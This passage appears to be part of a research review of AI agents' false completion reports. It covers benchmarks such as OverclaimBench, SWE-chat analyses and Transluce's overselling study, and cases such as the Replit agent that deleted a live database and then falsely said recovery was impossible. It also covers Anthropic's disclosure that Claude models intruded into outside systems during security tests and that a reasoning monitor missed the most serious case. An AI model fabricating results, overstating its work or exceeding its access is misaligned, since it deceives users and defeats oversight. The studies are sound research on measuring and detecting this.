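In another, the agent had to sell its worst-performing shareholding and spend the proceeds on its best. The forged replies marked the orders as "pending", and the page displayed that status when the agent reported that it had "successfully sold all 92 shares". No sale had taken place.

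The agents already had instructions to "verify the task is actually complete" before finishing. That wording evidently isn't enough, perhaps because an agent can take the green banner as verification. Yin and colleagues suggest reading back the relevant state before the agent finishes.

People coped much better with the same faults. Four research assistants attempted 140 of the tasks, and the faults lowered their first-attempt pass rate from 76.4% to 66.4%. On the faults designed to test verification, they passed 85% of a small sample, while the six agents passed 20–41% of the full set. So the sites offered enough evidence to discover the problem. The assistants were collaborators on the research project, though none attempted tasks on sites they had designed.

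Three further agents saw only screenshots. They ended just 38–51% of the altered runs with a completion action, and 65–94% of the runs they ended this way had failed. Two of the three mostly failed by repeating the same click until the run ended. These agents often reported nothing because they never got far enough to do so, not because having less to look at made them more candid about what they couldn't see.

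The faults are realistic, but Yin and colleagues chose how often they occur. A sixth of the altered runs involved forged confirmations, presumably far more than any working website produces. The figures measure how agents respond to false confirmations, and an employee would still need to know how often these occur in the company's own software.

### Withdrawing the ability to act

Wang and colleagues changed what the agent could do next. They wrote two-step tasks and stopped the script partway through. In a typical task, a user asks the agent to move a meeting and then notify the participants. The agent has moved the meeting but not sent the notices when its instructions require a status label. The correct label means that something has changed but work remains. COMPLETED would be wrong because it means that nothing remains to be done.

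In the control condition, the agent still had the tool for the second step. In the altered condition, the researchers removed the tool and added a line of data stating that another system would handle the pending step. The second step was unfinished in both conditions. Across nine models, false reports of completion rose from 6.2% of responses to 64.4%, with each model's rate rising by between 9 and 88 percentage points.

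The jump may not come only from losing the tool, because the researchers took away both the agent's ability to perform the second step and its responsibility for it. A model that reads "another system will handle this" could reasonably use COMPLETED to mean that it has nothing left to do, just as a person might tick off the job after handing the notices to a colleague. The label would then reflect an ambiguity about whose work it describes, though the user still suffers if everyone relies on it and nobody sends the notices.

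The models also reported more often when they lost the tool. In the control condition, only 30.7% of responses contained a label, and the models often went straight on to the next step instead. In the altered condition, 75.8% contained one. The share of labels that were COMPLETED rose from about a fifth to 85%, so a larger share of the reports were wrong.

A follow-up experiment with eight models varied the tool and the responsibility independently, along with whether the latest feedback suggested a problem. Removing the tool raised false completion in every model and with every wording tested, so responsibility can't be the whole explanation for the original jump. Assigning the step to another system also raised false completion. Removing the tool produced more correct reports too, because some models that could no longer act reported, correctly, that work remained. The net effect of removing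 the tool was to raise accuracy by between 0.3 and 18.7 points.

Asking the agent again did not work as a check. Wang and colleagues took a separate set of unfinished tasks that six models had labelled COMPLETED and asked the models again. All 820 answers were still COMPLETED. Even when they deleted the earlier wrong label from the conversation, no model corrected more than 0.6% of its answers. Asking "Are you sure?" gives the agent no new evidence, so a yes should not reassure the employee who asked.

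Agents made false completion claims much less often when they carried out the tasks live, with their tools intact. Of 576 such sessions, 1.6% ended because the agent claimed too early that it had finished. Another 22.7% ended early because the agent left out the required label, and some of those agents might have made a false claim if the session had continued.

Models also understate their progress. When Wang and colleagues added the status labels to tau2-bench's telecom tasks, five models did worst in the middle of a task. Of their wrong labels there, 82–90% named a stage they had already passed, and the other 10–18% marked the task complete too soon. Three newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, were right 74–100% of the time in the middle of a task but only 48–64% of the time once it was complete, and all their errors at that point understated their progress. For GPT-6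 Astra, the researchers had to strip some formatting before they could read the labels. Some of these errors may again come from the wording, because "completed" may not clearly describe a case that the model has transferred to a person.

If a model already understates finished work, a general instruction to be more cautious could add needless doubt to its accurate reports.

### Removing the evidence

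OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 included tests with missing images and broken tools. The missing-image tests are closer to the case of an agent that describes a record it has never opened, because they limit what the agent can know rather than what it can do. Studies from 2026 have extended the image test to many more models, including newer ones.

*Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) removed the images from 1,116 science questions and gave the remaining text to 28 models. In 2,888 of 31,248 attempts (9.2%), the models pointed out that something was missing. The rate varied widely between models. The other 90.8% were not necessarily fabrications, because the prompt asked for an answer and the question text often contains clues. But a reader of those answers would rarely have learned that the model had not seen the image.

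Models sometimes answer correctly about images they were never given. *MIRAGE* (2026) gave GPT-5.1 visual questions without the images, using one prompt that only asked the question and another that also mentioned the missing image and asked for a best guess. GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three benchmarks when the prompt mentioned the missing image. The proposed explanation is that, without the warning, the model exploits hidden patterns in the questions that it does not use when it is openly guessing. *Mirage Probes* (2026) describes such answers as confident and often correct, and the correct ones are a clear case of claims that are true but unsupported.

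*I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) tested how well models judge whether their inputs are sufficient. Restoring a missing input changed the answer for a median of up to 70.1% of the inputs in a task, and the models rarely predicted this. When a model said it lacked evidence, it was usually right. An employee would therefore have good reason to heed a "not verified" note, but could not take the absence of one as reassurance.

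These question-answering tests give the model no way to fetch the missing picture, whereas an agent that operates software can often look for missing evidence. The results help show what models tend to report when evidence is absent, but not whether an agent would look for it if it could.

### Cause and intent

The experiments with forged replies and missing tools identify conditions outside the model that make false reports more common. They reveal much less about how missing evidence leads to a false report. An agent might misread the screen, assume that its action worked, or produce a success message because runs normally end with one. All three leave the same final message in the log and the same unchanged record in the database.

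*Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) documents this problem in agents that control a body in a simulated house. The agent sees through a camera, carries out a task such as turning on a lamp, and receives no signal that an action has worked. It must finish with a report, such as "success", "fail", "on" or "closed", which the researchers compare with the true state of the house. GPT-5.4's report contradicted the true state in 54.0% of its 1,000 episodes, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's did in 24.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, had the highest rate of the ten models studied most closely, at 69.9%.

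For each of those ten models, 65–88% of the false reports of success came when the agent had made no progress, neither moving closer to the lamp nor changing anything relevant. Misleading confirmations cannot explain this, because the house gave none. Chen and colleagues suggest that the models misjudged what they saw or used the report to get out of the episode, but say they cannot distinguish between these explanations from their data. The format may have contributed, because every episode required a report and none of the recognised answers meant "I can't tell".

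The agents then received feedback telling them when an object was out of reach or an obstacle blocked the way. For four models, the share of episodes that ended with both a completed task and a correct report rose by 12 to 13 percentage points. GPT-5.4's rate of false reports fell by only 3.6 points and stayed above 50%. Claude Sonnet 4's false reports fell by 23 points, but its share of episodes with both a completed task and a correct report rose by less than one point, and it more often ended without any report. Better feedback about actions helps some models much more than others, at least in simulated houses, and may do little for a model that reports success regardless of what it has seen.

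Intent is even harder to determine, because a benchmark log contains only actions, messages and sometimes written reasoning. The best available evidence is the reasoning, which in the Qwen runs that Advani read included arguments that the task had succeeded. This suggests a faulty inference more than a plan to deceive. But a model's written reasoning may not match the process that produced its answer, so even sincere-sounding arguments cannot establish intent.

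The logs are better evidence of which failures agents admit. One developer ran browser agents based on two models, Mistral Small and gpt-oss-120b, 160 times on four simple tasks and compared their reports with the final page. The agents falsely reported success in 91 runs and never reported a failure. Both models passed the login task every time, but on two other tasks they falsely reported success in at least 18 of every 20 runs. Rates that extreme could reflect a flaw in the task or its check. The developer had already found five measurement errors, and no one else had run the experiment.

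In a separate test, the developer ended the login session halfway through the task, which brought back the login page. Mistral Small reported the problem in 18 of 20 runs. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* found the same contrast between explicit errors and a misleading "ok". Agents seem much more likely to report a failure that the software displays than one they would have to look for.

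## Coding agents' reports checked against their logs

A coding agent can usually look for failures that its software does not display by opening the project's files and running the tests. Its earlier commands and their output also normally remain in the text the model is working from. If it reports reading a file that it never opened, an inability to observe what happened can't explain the false report. The harness also logs every command, so researchers can check such a report even when they don't know whether the work was good.

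### Reviews that skipped files

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduces OverclaimBench, a benchmark in which an agent receives a folder of files and a request for a one-page review. The five tasks are to audit the security of a billing service, review server and network configurations, decide whether a payments service is ready for release, check 240 mathematical proofs, and plan a software team's next round of work from 519 documents. Each folder contains one to four planted defects, such as a fraud alarm that triggers no response.

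Even the largest folder fits in the context window of each of the eight proprietary models, so those agents had room to read everything. The prompt also includes a request for the agent to explain how it scoped the review.

Smyth and colleagues measured coverage from the transcripts. They counted a file as touched if at least one line unique to it appeared in the output of the agent's commands. This is a generous measure, since one line of a long file is enough. If a run left any file untouched, an AI judge compared the agent's final message and report with the list of touched files. The judge decided whether the agent had admitted the gap, not mentioned it or falsely claimed a complete review. Smyth and colleagues counted both silence and a false claim as misleading. They obtained eight verdicts on every incomplete run, and all eight agreed in 91% of cases.

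In 774 of 1,140 runs by 12 agents (67.9%), the agent left at least one file untouched. It falsely claimed a complete review in 409 of those runs, didn't mention the gap in 213 and admitted it in 152. Counting both false claims and silence, 80.4% of the incomplete reviews were misleading, or 54.6% of all runs. The misleading share of incomplete reviews ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

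In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 proofs, reported that it had read them all in full, and missed all three faulty ones. GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service. That was true, but a reader would probably assume that it had also opened them all. It had never opened 85 of them, and compiling a file doesn't show the agent what is in it. In a more honest run, Claude Opus 5 said how many proofs it had read line by line and called the unread ones "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

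Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file. The false claim itself did not cause the misses. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, partly because many of the admissions came from the proof review, where the defects were hard to spot. Reading the relevant lines mattered far more, since agents reported 83.2% of the defects when they had seen all of those lines and 1.8% otherwise. When an agent admits a gap, the user knows that someone still has to read the remaining files.

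There is some evidence that users can rely on agents' admissions of partial completion or failure. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build and improve other agents, compares their final reports with the record of their work. All nine reports that conflicted with the record claimed completion, while none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure conflicted with it. The numbers are small, but agents seem to err mostly by overstating what they did.

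OverclaimBench's rates come from long, tedious reviews, and an agent with only three files to check would presumably do much better. Smyth and colleagues made the folders demanding partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They refined the scenarios mainly by testing Claude Opus.

### Adding subagents

Many coding agents can start other agents, called subagents, that each do part of the work and report their findings. If an agent skips files because there are too many, subagents might solve the problem. Smyth and colleagues reran six of the models on the same five scenarios, forbidding subagents in 600 runs and requiring them in another 600.

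| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading reports on incomplete reviews | 276 (80.7%) | 183 (93.8%) |
| Admissions of incomplete coverage | 66 | 12 |

With subagents, the agents read more and found more defects, and the number of misleading reports fell by a third, so a user would be better off with them. But when files still went unread, the agents hardly ever admitted it. The share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose because of the Claude models, since the GPT models misled in over 90% of theirs with or without subagents.

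The experiment doesn't explain why admissions became so rare. The agents most likely to admit a gap may have been the ones that closed it once they had help. Perhaps the main agent also often didn't know about the gap, because it relied on summaries that didn't list unread files. Anthropic acknowledges in its safety document for Opus 5, which Smyth and colleagues quote, that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

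Every agent could open every file, yet most runs ended in a misleading report, which suggests that access alone is not enough. The agent still had to open the files or check its claim against its own record of what it had opened, and that check requires no further observation. In one security audit, Claude Fable 5 touched 41 of about 100 files but reported that it had read "the full service source", when it could have reported the actual number. Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards reports that look successful, though they did not test this.

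### False claims in developers' own sessions

Benchmark tasks may not resemble ordinary work. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is a public collection of about 6,000 sessions in which open-source developers used coding agents on their own projects. The developers chose to record their sessions. About 83% of the sessions used Claude Code.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) starts with SWE-chat cases in which a user challenged an agent's claim and the agent conceded that the claim was wrong or unsupported. The paper sorts 339 such claims, which it calls unfaithful, into four categories and eleven subtypes. Some claims fit more than one category.

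| Category | Claims | Subtypes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 (69%) | Unfinished work reported as complete (110); behaviour promised under conditions the code does not handle (71); a limited step or check treated as proof that a feature works (56) | "All changes are in place", although some input boxes on the page still lacked the requested dropdown |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13%) | Wrong check result (21), action (13) or quantity (11) | 14 pending tasks reported when the folder held 10 |
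| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12%) | Unproven cause (25); incorrect rule (17) | One audio component blamed for silence, although no test had isolated it |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8%) | Wrong object (13), version (12) or source (3) | A fix described as part of a set of changes that had merged an hour before the fix existed |

The 56 claims that treated a limited check as proof most resemble the case of the agent that looks again at the open address form. In one case, an agent rebuilt a plugin that had been hanging when the user started a program called OpenCode. It tested the plugin with a mock client, a simple stand-in for the real program, and the plugin started in 19 milliseconds. The agent told the user that it should now start normally. The user tried it at once, and it hung again. The test had passed, but it could not show how the plugin would behave inside OpenCode.

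An agent can also filter out information it needs for an accurate report. In another session, an agent ran a linter, a program that looks for errors in code, and kept only the lines of output beginning with "Checked." It read that the linter had checked 236 files and applied no fixes, and reported "All clean." A later run found a formatting error and showed that the same line can appear alongside warnings, which the filter would have removed.

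Agents' own tests can mislead them in the same way. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Gupta (2026) gave ten coding agents chains of 20 requests, each building on the one before. The agents declared a request done once their own tests passed. When those tests had missed a mistake, the next request failed about twice as often. The agents completed 95% of requests given singly but 51% of those in chains. Reviewing the code did not make up for weak tests, because the agents judged correctly whether an implementation worked only 53% of the time.

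Yang and colleagues' categories come from errors that users noticed and agents admitted, so the shares probably overstate problems that are easy to see. Users will complain about a plugin that hangs sooner than about a mistaken explanation of why it used to hang. To measure how common unfaithful claims are, the researchers drew a separate random sample of sessions and examined one report from each. Of 435 work reports, 162 (37.2%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more. One researcher labelled the reports and another verified the labels. They did not count a claim as unfaithful merely because the agent had run no test, and they left claims unresolved when the log held too little evidence to judge them, so the true share could be higher.

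They also built a detector, FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the log that precedes it. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. The same model, given only a request to find unfaithful claims, caught 60%, and 79% of its alarms were correct. FaithDetector scored 93% on macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on faithful and unfaithful claims, while the model given only the request scored 80%.

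This is a strong result for a program that reads only the report and the log. But Yang and colleagues designed both the detector and the labels, so both may contain the same mistakes. The detector also can't check anything the log omits. For example, it can detect that an agent tested a plugin only with a mock client, but not whether the plugin starts.

### How serious the overselling was

Unfaithful claims can be as minor as a miscounted to-do list or as serious as an invented test result. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, published in August 2026, separates the serious cases from the rest. Transluce, a research organisation that makes tools for analysing agents' transcripts, examined about 8,600 sessions from SWE-chat and its own work. It used Claude Opus 5 as a judge to find "overselling", where a reasonable user would come away believing that the work was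 better, more complete or more thoroughly verified than the evidence in the session supports.

The judge found overselling in 34.7% of the SWE-chat sessions, but rated it severe in only 1.8%. Overselling counted as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, for example if it concealed that the agent had deleted user data. In one severe case, a broken tool for asking the user questions returned 16 empty answers. The agent made up a specific decision for each, saved them as the user's own, and presented a summary of them. The user then asked where the answers had come from.

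Transluce also describes a milder case, much like the address example. A user complained that a link was missing from a web page. The agent published the code for the link and then requested the page, but was redirected to the login screen. It still listed the link under "Verified working". Transluce counts this as overselling, though a close call. It doesn't count the case as severe, because the user could check the page at a glance and the agent had good reason to expect the link to be there. The verification report is still false, since the agent's check couldn't have shown the link. Many such reports would fall outside the 1.8%.

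In Transluce's own sessions, the same judge found overselling in 5.7% and severe overselling in 0.1%. The headline figure of about 2% therefore applies only to the SWE-chat sessions. More than three-quarters of the SWE-chat sessions came from one model, Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic has since released newer versions. Rates for individual models ranged from 17% to 62%, but developers used the models for different work, and Transluce warns against comparing them.

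### What the summaries leave out

Even a report with no false claims can leave a developer with little idea of what happened. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared agents' closing messages with the logs of 5,851 SWE-chat sessions. On average, a message referred to 9.4% of the actions the agent had taken. The median session had 59 actions and a closing message with four claims. Low coverage is not a fault in itself, since a message that covered everything would be as long as the log. But a model given only the closing message scored 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1 at reconstructing which kinds of action the agent had taken.

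A short report is also a weak warning sign. In sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, the share of actions missing from the reports was only about 1.6 percentage points higher than in other sessions.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also found that when agents departed from their stated plans, their closing messages tended to resemble the plans more than what they had done. The comparison uses broad types of action, such as reading, writing and running commands, so it cannot show that a particular sentence is false. But it suggests that a false report could arise when an agent plans to run the tests, does something else, and then describes the session as if it had followed the plan. In one session, an agent reported "All tests pass" when it had searched the text of the test files but never run a test.

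Coding agents can often supply information missing from their reports when asked. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) paused agents during 37 coding tasks and asked them about failures, decisions and remaining risks. The agents' answers scored 93.6%. On the same questions, a model that had read only the agents' reports scored 52.0%, while one with the full log scored 92.7%. Even after repairs that passed hidden tests, a model scored 35 points lower with the reports than with the log.

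In one task, an agent working on the web framework Django discovered that, with some custom user accounts, changing a password could cause a server error on the user's other devices, but its reports did not convey this. More often, according to two human annotators, the report mentioned the relevant matter but gave too little detail to answer the question. Xu and colleagues drew the questions from the logs, so some concerned details that no supervisor would need. But the gap was about as large for questions that two AI models judged relevant to supervision.

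Wang and colleagues' agents only repeated their wrong answers when asked again. Xu and colleagues' results suggest that a developer would do better to ask a specific question, such as which tests the agent ran after its final edit, but Xu and colleagues did not test whether such questions would expose a false claim.

### Why the rates differ so much

The published rates range from below 2% to above 80%, even though all the studies compare agents' reports with records of what the agents did.

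| Source | Share of what | What counts | Who labelled | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | Incomplete reviews | Unread files denied or not disclosed | Program and AI judge | 80.4% |
| Smyth and colleagues | All reviews | The same | Program and AI judge | 54.6% |
| Yang and colleagues | Work reports | At least one false or unsupported claim | Researchers | 37.2% |
| Transluce | SWE-chat sessions | Any overselling | AI judge | 34.7% |
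| Transluce | Transluce's own sessions | Any overselling | AI judge | 5.7% |
| Transluce | SWE-chat sessions | Severe overselling | AI judge | 1.8% |

As with the benchmark runs, part of the difference comes from the denominator. Smyth and colleagues' two rates differ only in this respect. Rates are lower still when each claim is counted separately. Yang and colleagues' accuracy results imply that about a fifth of the claims they could settle were unfaithful. The share of reports with at least one unfaithful claim is higher because a typical report makes several claims.

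The severity threshold affects the rate even more. Within the same SWE-chat sessions, Transluce's rate falls from 34.7% to 1.8% when only severe cases count. A narrow definition can also lower the rate. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) counts only runs in which an agent set a "verified" flag without a relevant check after its final edit. This happened in 22 of 510 runs (about 4%) under one condition and 32 of 510 (about 6%) under another. These figures exclude agents that only implied they had tested the code.

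Transluce's rate from SWE-chat is similar to that of Yang and colleagues, but the two measure different things. Yang and colleagues examined one report per session, whereas Transluce's judge read every message and rated the session by its worst moment, even if the agent later corrected itself. That should make Transluce's rate higher, but it is slightly lower. One likely reason is that Transluce counted a claim only if the agent could easily have given an accurate report. If an agent sincerely but wrongly promised that its code would handle a case, Yang and colleagues could count the promise as unfaithful and Transluce might not.

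The studies also used different tasks. Smyth and colleagues chose work that tempts an agent to skip files, while the SWE-chat sessions include many small requests with little to overstate. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), an essay that influenced both OverclaimBench and Transluce's study, Ryan Greenblatt writes that such behaviour is probably more common and more visible when agents work on difficult, hard-to-check tasks with little supervision. The sixfold difference between SWE-chat and Transluce's own sessions, under the same judge and rules, shows how much the tasks, users and models can matter, but not which of them was responsible.

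The choice of labeller can also change the result. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, decide whether the logs supported agents' claims, then checked 99 of its decisions by hand. The model had accepted 66 of those claims, while the human coder accepted 36. The researchers therefore drew no conclusion from the model's estimate that 35.3% of all claims were unsupported, although it is close to the other two SWE-chat figures. Transluce used a much stronger model and checked it against a small set of hand-labelled sessions, so that model may be less lenient. Yang and colleagues had people read the reports, which avoids this problem but limited them to a few hundred reports.

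## Claims about deployed systems

A coding agent's log can show that a test passed without containing any information about the website customers are using. The agent normally works on a copy of the project in a workspace, such as a folder on a developer's computer. Customers use another copy, which runs on other machines with its own settings and database. An agent that reports "the bug is fixed" may have observed only the workspace.

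### Why the workspace can mislead

Suppose a company's website drops flat numbers from customers' addresses, and a developer asks an agent to fix the form. The agent corrects the code and the tests pass in the workspace, but the live website may still drop flat numbers.

The live site may run different software from the machine where an agent tested the code. Holloran (2026), in *"Tests Pass" Is a Claim, Not a Fact*, describes five months of running a group of coding agents. In one case all 3,933 tests passed on the local machine, but one failed twice on the team's build server. The server's newer version of Node, the program that runs the code, was fast enough to expose a timing error that the older version never triggered.

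Real settings and real data can also break code that passes its tests. For *SRE-Marathon*, a benchmark of cloud repair, Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) wrote plausible code changes that pass a service's unit tests but break it under ordinary traffic. One adds a price check that reads only the whole-number part of a price, so the shop rejects anything under a dollar. In a configuration fault, the code looks for a setting under a new name while the live system still supplies the old one. The researchers invented these faults, but they cite a study of a large cloud service in which code and configuration bugs accounted for 39.5% of high-severity incidents.

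Permissions can differ too. The agent's test account may be able to write to database fields that the live website's account can't. The new code also may not have reached customers. A browser can keep a stored copy of the old form, a build system can reuse an outdated component, and many companies update their servers a few at a time, so some customers get the old version for several minutes while others get the new one.

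Finally, other people keep working on the system, and a colleague might reverse the fix an hour later. One of Holloran's changes passed its checks at 03:13 and failed them at 03:20 with no new code, because someone had published a security warning in between.

### One fix, from edit to live site

The address fix passes through five stages, and the agent can make a different honest report at each.

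| Stage | Check | Report that a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Edit | Read the saved file back from disk | "I changed the form's code. I have not run it." |
| Local test | Run a test that saves an address with a flat number | "The new test passes in my workspace." |
| Shared build | Find the build server's result for this exact version of the code | "This version builds and passes the team's checks." |
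| Deployment | Read the version number from every live server | "All the live servers are running the new version." |
| Live behaviour | Save a test customer's address through the public site, then look it up in the live database | "I saved an address on the live site at 14:05, and the record includes the flat number." |

Holloran's agents often reported success after local tests on changes that then failed in the shared build, where a server assembles each change and runs the team's checks. Two agents made the same change to a project's build instructions and reported that the tests passed, but both changes failed on the server within minutes. When asked, one of the agents admitted that it had read only the end of the test output. More often, agents had run the wrong checks. The server applied a stricter quality test than the one they had chosen, and in one batch 2 of 7 changes failed it.

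Holloran now makes the agents run the server's own commands and paste the test program's summary line into their reports. A developer can compare that line with the server's log in seconds. The line is still evidence about the tests, not the live site, and Holloran acknowledges that an agent could make it up.

During deployment, a success message may mean only that the hosting platform accepted the request. Tian and colleagues had to be sure that their faulty code was running before they tested agents on it. A new error on the site didn't prove this, so they also checked that the new image (the packaged copy of the software that servers run) contained text from the patch and that no earlier image did. An agent could confirm a fix in the same way.

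The bug's disappearance is also weak evidence that the agent fixed it, because somebody else may have done so. In the benchmark, each fault lasts four to twelve minutes and then ends by itself. Tian and colleagues don't credit an agent with a recovery that happens only when the fault ends this way, but an agent that sees the recovery could easily report it as its own work.

The live check comes closest to showing what the developer wants to know, but it covers only one account at one moment, and the agent needs access to perform it. The agent in Transluce's study that reached only a login screen had not completed this check.

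### Files missing from the disk

*Antigravity bug* (2026), a user report filed on May 15, describes a failure in Antigravity, Google's AI coding environment. An agent running Gemini 3 Flash proposed changes to seven files, two of them new, and the user clicked "Accept all". The agent reported that it had implemented and verified the feature, and it supplied a printout of passing tests. The user then searched the disk and the project's history and found neither of the new files.

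Those searches are good evidence that the two files were missing, though the searches were reported by the user. The user's broader claim that none of the seven changes existed is less well supported. The bug report quotes the agent as saying that the user had found part of one change on the disk.

The cause is unknown. When the user presented the evidence, the agent replied that its edits had been waiting in a temporary area for the user's approval, that it had run the tests too early, and that it had invented the results. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the files were still missing after the user approved them. The editor may have failed to write the files, and the agent may have separately made up the test results. The test command's original output would help settle this, but the bug report doesn't include it. The agent's explanation is also a report about events it may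 not have observed, and it came after the user had told the agent what was wrong.

The same user describes an earlier case in which the agent reported that a service was "active" while it was repeatedly crashing and restarting. Such a service runs part of the time, so a single status check could have correctly returned "active". The agent would have needed to check again a minute later.

### A false report that data was lost

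In July 2025 an agent made by Replit, a platform for building and hosting software, deleted data from a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable in a statement quoted by Fortune (2025). The agent had been working in development but could reach the live data. Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

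The agent then gave Lemkin a false report about recovery. In posts that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that the agent had called a rollback impossible and said that it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin later found that the rollback worked. Fortune instead describes the recovery as manual, but in both accounts the data came back.

Most of the false reports in benchmarks and coding logs overstate success. This one overstated the damage, which could have been just as harmful if Lemkin had believed it and abandoned the data. Caution about claiming success would not have prevented it, because the agent also needed evidence before saying that recovery was impossible.

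It is unclear how much the agent could have known. The Stack quotes a description of the rollback feature as covering "any database changes", but the same passage refers to the "development environment", so the feature may not have covered the live database. An agent in that position could have reported that it had deleted the data and had not tested whether a rollback would restore it. Lemkin suspected that the agent had either invented its answer or not known about the recovery options, and the public accounts don't show which is true.

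Tom's Hardware reports that the agent also told Lemkin it had "panicked instead of thinking". This statement established nothing about the cause, because a model asked to explain a disaster will usually produce an explanation. This one resembles what a person might say.

### Real or simulated surroundings

An agent can also be wrong about whether the system it is working on is live. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside organisations' systems during security tests. It described a fourth incident in a fuller assessment that September. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

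The models therefore started with a reason to believe that nothing they touched was real. As they worked, they received much evidence to the contrary, which some explained away. One spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real and concluded that it was on a replica of the entire internet. It eventually recognised its mistake and stopped. But when Anthropic reran the episode from various points, the model usually carried on.

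For the most serious incident, Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the same tool outputs one at a time, without the history. The copies were much more likely than the original to interpret the outputs as signs of a real system. Part of this difference is reasonable, since the copies presumably hadn't been told that they were in a simulation. But the difference also shows that the outputs contained usable evidence.

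In July, Anthropic suggested that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation and said it should not have inferred what Claude believed from what Claude wrote. Its experiments supported the withdrawal. In the most serious case, stronger hints that the surroundings were real made the model more willing to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning combined with recklessness, so a more accurate view of the surroundings might not have been enough to prevent it.

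Anthropic tested an AI monitor that reads models' reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. It found that the monitor would have missed the most serious incident because it accepted the claim in the reasoning that the environment was simulated. Advani's judges similarly tended to accept confident closing messages.

In a simulated copy of that incident, two newer models took seriously harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for the original model. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the test can't show whether they would recognise a live system.

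### From cases to rates

Case reports can show that a failure is possible and, when records survive, which check would have caught it. A search of the disk showed that the files were missing, and trying the rollback showed that the report of permanent loss was false. But people rarely write about agents that report correctly, so the number of published cases can't be used to estimate how common the failure is. Anthropic ran a much more systematic search of about 481 million transcripts and found no further incidents as severe as the four, but it was looking for unauthorized access, not false reports.

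Benchmarks of cloud repair can measure how often agents declare a repair finished when it isn't, because researchers break a running service themselves and test it after the agent stops. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) has 20 such tasks on business applications, including an online shop and a workplace chat system. The agent has an hour and can query the service's measurements and logs. Once it finishes, simulated customers keep using the service for three minutes while a program measures errors and delays. Further checks restart the affected part or repeat whatever triggered the fault, and look for changes the agent was not allowed to make.

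Ten models made 3,000 attempts, of which 1,948 failed. In 317 of the failures, the agent ran out of time or steps without declaring that it had finished. In the other 1,631, the agent declared that it had finished. These failures account for 61% of the 2,675 declarations.

Some of those declarations came from attempts that failed for other reasons, such as when the agent restored the service but changed a forbidden setting. In 756 attempts, or 28% of declarations, the service was still outside its normal limits when the agent declared completion. In 782 attempts, some of them the same ones, the repair held at first but did not survive a restart or the next trigger. The agents didn't know exactly which tests they would face, so some of these declarations may have fairly described the service at that moment, but they were still poor grounds for telling an employer that the problem was over.

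Agents were especially unreliable when a service had several faults. In 595 attempts at such tasks, they carried out only part of the reference repair. They declared 549 of these attempts complete, but only 15 of the 595 passed. Fu and colleagues write that agents tend to declare success once the alarm stops.

Even a correct repair could lead to a premature report. Agents took every step of the reference repair in 1,638 attempts, but 672 of those attempts still failed. About half of the 672 failed only because the service had not recovered, sometimes due to a backlog of work that was still clearing. Most of the others failed a safety check, often because the agent kept making changes and spoiled its own repair.

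Checking more often didn't seem to help. Agents that made nine or more read-only checks after completing the repair passed 52% of the time, compared with 63% for those that made fewer than five. The gap doesn't show that checking does harm, since an agent that sees signs of trouble has more reason to keep looking. But the number of checks is a poor guide to whether a report is reliable.

Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) found a comparable range in *SREGym*, which tested somewhat older models on 90 problems. The agent makes a final submission to signal that the repair is complete, and a program then checks the live system. Between 40% and 79% of repairs succeeded, depending on the agent, the model and the amount of unrelated disturbance. The other 21% to 60% include attempts that timed out, so the share of false completion signals is probably lower.

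Agents in the same benchmark repaired 22% to 62% of the faults they had misdiagnosed. Some matched a familiar symptom to a standard remedy, and others kept trying until the service recovered. A report that an agent "found the cause and fixed it" can therefore be wrong about the cause even when the fix restored the service.

The choice of check matters. Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, examined 310 records of agents investigating faults in ITBench, another cloud benchmark. For Gemini 3 Flash, faulty verification was 52% more common in failed investigations than in successful ones. They recommend requiring agents to produce evidence, such as a cleared alert, before they can finish. But Clark and colleagues point out that in 8 of ITBench's 18 repair problems, repeatedly restarting parts of the service clears the alert without fixing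 the defect.

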